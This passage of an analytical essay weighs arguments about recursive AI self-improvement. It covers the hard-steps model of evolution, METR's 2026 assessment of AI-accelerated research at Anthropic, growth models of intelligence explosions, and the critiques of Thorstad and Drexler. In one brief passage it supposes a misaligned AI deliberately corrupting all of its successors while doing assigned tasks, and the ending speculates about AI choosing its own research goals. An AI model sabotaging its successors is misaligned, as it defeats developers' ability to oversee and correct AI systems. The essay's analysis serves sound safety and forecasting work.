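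Kruel also imagines speeding up the whole of ancient Babylon. The Babylonians would make some discoveries sooner, but many would still depend on experiments that took as long as ever. Yudkowsky answers that a fast civilisation would learn more from the data it already had and would put its effort into faster instruments. He expected that if thinking alone could work out a protein's shape from its sequence, machines built at the molecular scale would probably follow soon afterwards. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved this problem for single proteins in 2020, and no such machines have followed. AlphaFold is a narrow system that can't build on its own results, so this doesn't refute a prediction about superintelligence. But it does show that years of laboratory work can remain after the theoretical part of a problem is solved.

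In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel accepts that intelligent designers have advantages over evolution because they can plan ahead, skip useless intermediate designs and borrow one another's solutions. But he thinks that designers and evolution both depend on luck for anything truly new, and he doubts that designers are far ahead of evolution. Aircraft, for instance, are still less manoeuvrable than birds. A harpy eagle can carry more than three-quarters of its own weight, while the maximum take-off weight of a large cargo version of the Boeing 747 is almost double its empty weight.

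A commenter replied that small things are stronger for their size than large ones, whatever the quality of the design, so the eagle's lifting power proves little. The comparison also depends on which abilities we choose. When engineers sent people to the Moon, which no animal could have evolved to reach, they had never built anything as agile as a dragonfly. Dates are more useful than designs for judging the speed of progress. Powered aircraft crossed the Atlantic 16 years after their first flight, which is less than one human generation.

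### Whether intelligence needed extraordinary luck

Shulman and Bostrom point out a gap in the argument that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence if blind evolution could. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves will still live on a planet where it did. So we can't tell from our own existence whether intelligence was easy to evolve or almost impossible.

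The right conclusion depends partly on an unsettled question about probability. Under one rule, we reason as if we were a random sample of all observers, and our existence supports neither view. Another rule also favours theories with more observers like us, so it overwhelmingly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom are wary of drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence about biology, and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of rule.

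Other animals provide some evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, because our existence guarantees only that it evolved among our own ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Getting from a simple nervous system to fairly flexible intelligence therefore can't have required extraordinary luck each time, unless the common ancestor had some rare feature that made it possible.

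No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this may be partly because humans reached it first. They took over the niche and may have helped drive Neanderthals to extinction.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared after a large part of the Earth's habitable lifetime had passed. He saw no reason for the time evolution needs to be close to the lifetime of a star. He proposed that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet has, so it rarely appears, and tends to appear late when it does. Evolution would have to pass through one or more "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available. Carter first suggested one or two of these steps, and *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) considers a larger number.

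If n hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them within time t is proportional to tⁿ. With five steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 32 times as likely to complete them. On the rare planets that succeed, the steps should be spread fairly evenly over the available time, however much they differ in difficulty. Hanson compares this to picking five locks in an hour. Among people who succeed, a lock that normally takes 100 hours will take about as long as one that normally takes ten, because anyone who spent longer ran out of time.

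Under the hard-steps model, five hard steps in 5.5 billion habitable years should be about 0.9 billion years apart on average. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) examines five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are 0.84 billion years apart on average, which fits the model well, but Mills and colleagues think there may have been no hard steps.

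Most of the candidate steps seem to have happened only once, which makes them look improbable, but Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. A step may have happened several times, with all but one lineage dying out without a recognisable trace. The first lineage to succeed may have occupied the niche and kept out later ones. Or it may have destroyed the conditions it came from, as when living things filled the air with oxygen and made it much harder for life to begin again.

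Oxygen could also explain why humans appeared so late. Mills and colleagues estimate that people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and that the air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years. If so, humans could not have lived on Earth during the first 91% of its history, even if intelligence could otherwise have evolved easily. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Oxygen might itself have risen only by luck, in which case the hard steps would be geological instead of biological.

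The most recent steps matter most for comparisons with AI. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step probably happened since human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, about six million years ago. Yudkowsky goes further and considers the time since *Australopithecus* too short for even one. If they are right, human intelligence grew from ape-like intelligence mostly through ordinary natural selection rather than extraordinary luck. A lack of oxygen can't explain why this took three million years, since the air had contained enough long before. Long generations and undirected mutations can explain much of that time, and neither limit applies to software.

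## AI research at the leading laboratories: self-improvement assigned by people

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. A researcher asks a model to speed up some training code or find out why an experiment failed, and the model does it because that is the task. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, the model doesn't need a goal that gives it a reason to improve itself. It doesn't even need to notice that the work will lead to a more capable model. The company has the reason and decides to act on it, so this kind of self-improvement can happen even if the first two steps of the classic argument are wrong. The models could in principle refuse to help, but they generally haven't. The remaining questions are how fast the process can go and how long it can last.

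### Who does what

People still choose which ideas to try, which of those deserve a large training run, and how much computing power each team gets. Models write much of the code, help run experiments and summarise the results. When a new model does well in testing, researchers start using it for the next round of work, often before customers can.

The most detailed public account of this loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let it examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development (R&D). Staff said the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own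 to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

People also decide what counts as an improvement, and they keep changing the criterion. Once models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, someone has to write a harder one. METR relied on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. The AECI combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, and it favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. A model that became much better at judging which research ideas were worth pursuing might score barely higher, although that skill could matter most for the next round of improvement.

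### The evidence for a doubling

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and data on staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used for training. They found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

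| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, published with its model Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |

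METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the fourth row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who left out the unreleased models could still argue that there had been one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate.

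METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If Anthropic is now progressing at twice the old rate, that guess implies a rate of about 1.2 times the old one without AI. AI's share is much harder to establish than the acceleration itself, because nobody can observe the same company doing the same year's research without AI.

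METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An advance like that raises scores whether people or AI systems came up with it.

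Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to its best internal model said in informal polls in October that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed isn't the same as the company's. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about an earlier survey, including about exactly what employees were asked.

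A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be roughly right, though. Suppose a project's time is split evenly between people's work and waiting for experiments. If AI makes people's work 12 times as fast, the project takes 54% as long as before, a 1.85-fold speedup. Even if their work took no time, research would only double in speed.

Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, argues that an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic produced doesn't mean eight times the research, because research needs computing power as well as labour. In one example from the discussion of Kwa's analysis, a team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

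The public can't check most of METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

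We therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks is ideal. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. I would still trust METR's estimate more than the company's public figures, given how those compare with its private ones.

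### Anthropic's threshold and other companies

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The survey cited in the report had problems, including its sample size, and Anthropic overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

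Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one private indicator. It said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

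METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, concluding after reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", thezvi reports. In a November 5 statement published by ETV Bharat, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but left the company's position on its policy to a report Anthropic planned to publish in the following weeks.

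Evidence from other companies is thinner. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028. Google DeepMind gave a more concrete example in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to propose changes to programs and keeps those that do well in automatic tests. AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's own training 23% faster. This cut total training time by only 1%, which suggests the calculation had taken about a twentieth of that time.

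### Whether each doubling comes sooner than the last

In a simple growth model, whether a loop like this speeds up depends mainly on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software (A) doubles when total research effort so far (I) doubles. I includes research by both people and AI, and A is how much work an AI can do with a given amount of computing power.

Suppose AI does all the research with a fixed amount of computing power. Doubling A then doubles the amount of research that AI does each day, so in suitable units

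dI/dt = I^r.

The time it takes to get from I to 2I is proportional to I^(1−r). Each doubling of I therefore multiplies the length of the next one by 2^(1−r). If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 3.5 years | 20.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
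| 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

With r = 1.2, even infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years. Nobody expects that to happen, but the model could still describe the first few doublings well.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. Allowing for limits on how far software can improve, they estimated about a 60% chance that automating AI research would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten. Epoch AI's estimates from 2024 include about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and more than 1 for computer vision. The r for AI research could differ from all of Epoch AI's estimates, which are for particular kinds of software.

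AI progress also comes from adding computing power. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) combines both sources in a measure called effective compute, which is how much more computing power older methods would have needed to match a newer model. If the newer model uses twice the computing power of an older one, and its methods need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The r model covers only the gains from better methods.

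Extra researchers are less useful if they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same computers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, discusses a model from economics that takes this into account:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is below 1 if doubling the labour less than doubles the progress, and β is higher if ideas get harder to find more quickly. With AI doing the research on a fixed amount of computing power, L is proportional to A, and r equals λ/β. If β were 0.6 and researchers never got in one another's way, λ would be 1 and r would be 1.67, so each doubling of A would take less time than the last. If doubling the labour raised progress by only 41%, with the same β, λ would be 0.5 and r would be 0.83, so each doubling of A would take longer than the last.

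A shortage of computing power for experiments could decide whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down. A million AI researchers with enough computing power for only a thousand experiments would spend most of their time waiting or checking one another's plans. They could also choose experiments more carefully, run them on smaller models and find ways for each one to use less computing power, but it is hard to know how much that would help. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

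### What a shrinking cycle can do

The r model treats improvement as continuous, but a new AI model arrives all at once, after someone has designed, trained and tested it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that improvement in separate cycles allows different kinds of growth. The paper distinguishes growth that is merely faster than exponential from growth towards a vertical asymptote, where ability would pass every finite level before a certain date. In the usual continuous model, with growth proportional to a power of A, any growth faster than exponential has an asymptote, but growth in separate cycles can be faster than exponential without one.

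Suppose each cycle takes a year and adds A² to the system's ability, A. Starting from 2, ability rises to 6, then 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and passes 10 trillion in the fifth year. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite at any date, because the system has completed a finite number of cycles and each has added a finite amount. Ability can reach a vertical asymptote only if cycle time, which the paper calls generation time, approaches zero.

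Cycle time also has to shrink quickly enough. Halving it every time is enough, as in Yudkowsky's scenario of ever-faster machines. But if the cycles take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, more than 12,000 fit into the first ten years, but the total time still grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. The paper's theorem is that growth has an asymptote exactly when two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time.
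- The gains from all the cycles add up to more than any finite amount.

The gains can even get smaller. Adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 is enough, because those gains still add up without limit.

An asymptote can be far off, however. If the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years, all the cycles together take about 101 years. A system with an asymptote in the next century could be much less dangerous than one that has no asymptote but becomes a hundred times more capable every year.

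According to the paper, cycle times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as rewriting the code around a fixed language model, are very short, but they probably soon run out of improvements, as the self-editing programs' reliance on an unchanged model would suggest. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades.

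Growth could be very rapid even if improvement cycles cannot shrink below a minimum length. Suppose each cycle improves a system by 10%. The first takes 13 weeks, and each is 10% shorter than the last until they reach a minimum of one week. At first the system improves at a rate of 46% a year. After 25 cycles, or about 2.3 years, cycles reach the minimum, and the system's ability then grows 142-fold a year. With a minimum of one month, it would grow only about threefold a year. The minimum cycle length therefore greatly affects growth, and the paper suggests that governments could require companies to report their cycle times.

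The training dates of Anthropic's recent models give only a rough idea of its cycle time. It finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. But training runs can overlap, and the development of a model that finished in September may have depended little on one that finished in July.

The paper also warns against relying on a single measure of ability. One popular measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete reliably. A model that never made mistakes on the kinds of tasks in the test would have an infinite time horizon, even if it learned slowly or lacked creativity. Likewise, METR's estimate of doubled progress applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to messier ones.

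### Thorstad's doubts

A doubling of the pace is much less than the claim Thorstad disputes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which is that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have given. Thorstad's objections include the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, bottlenecks, physical limits such as energy and heat, and cases such as chess, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance.

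Chess is an awkward example because the apparent rate of improvement depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Elo ratings are a logarithm of playing strength. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially when measured by those odds. Neither scale measures how much faster a more capable AI would do research, which is what matters for the self-improvement loop.

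The falling productivity of chip research is also weaker evidence against acceleration than it seems. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. The research needed each year to keep up that pace grew eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort. An r of 5 would be far above the threshold for acceleration, so a self-improvement loop can speed up even as ideas get much harder to find. However, this comparison overstates the case for acceleration, because chipmakers also had to build ever more expensive factories, which faster chips can't do.

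Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks has held up better. If Anthropic's staff are even half right about their own productivity, a very large increase in research labour has only doubled the pace of progress. But METR had also expected diminishing returns and dependence on computing power to make a marked acceleration unlikely, and it found one anyway. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

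We can't tell from one year's doubling whether r is above or below 1, because companies are still handing over tasks to AI. Each task they hand over adds research labour, which can speed up progress even if r is 0.8. The difference might not show until AI does every task and that source of acceleration is gone. Progress would then begin to slow if r is 0.8, but if r is 1.2 it would keep speeding up until something else got in the way.

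Thorstad could therefore be right about the long run but wrong to reassure anyone about the next few years. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed there, each year would bring a decade of progress, even without an intelligence explosion.

### Many services instead of one agent

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that AI could automate AI research without any single agent having self-improvement as a goal. *Reframing Superintelligence* describes research as a collection of tasks, such as proposing a design, training it and testing the result. A separate AI service, with a limited job and budget, could do each one. Better services would help develop other services, so AI research would speed up. This would be recursive self-improvement by an industry rather than a mind. The industry could also become general, because it could develop a new service for any task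 people wanted done.

A common objection is that agents will outcompete separate services. People would rather give one system a whole project than divide it into pieces and check each one, and a system with access to the whole project can detect problems that separate checks would miss. Drexler replies that large projects already work by dividing up tasks, and that a system can do a long and complicated job without a final goal that extends beyond it.

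Drexler was largely right about how the work would be organised. People at Anthropic assign tasks to AI, most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting them, and the process doesn't depend on Claude wanting to improve future versions of itself. But the tools are much more general than many people would have expected from the word "services". One model can write the code, analyse the experiment and draft the report, and agents often work for hours on projects that a person would once have split up.

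That makes one of the safety benefits of Drexler's scheme harder to get. Separate services from different developers could check one another's work, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions a worse possibility, that a single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all of its successors. It could do this while carrying out assigned tasks, so the model's goals still matter for safety even though the loop can run without them.

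The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes a related argument in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016). People can build computers only because they belong to a civilisation with mines, factories, markets and millions of specialists. He therefore expects improvement to come from the whole economy, with cognitive ability as one contributor among many, and doubts that a single system could get far ahead by redesigning its own software.

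Anthropic's progress fits the first part of this well, since it depends on chips from other companies, huge data centres, staff and investors' money. But METR's finding that training compute, the main physical input, didn't grow any faster is a problem for the second part. If METR is right about the cause, most of the extra speed came from better software. That is a large effect from one contributor, although it might fade if the others stopped growing.

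Both views also describe a period in which people still direct the research. According to thezvi, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Trends like this often change, but if Claude came to choose the research projects itself, its own goals would start to affect what it improved and how far it took those improvements.
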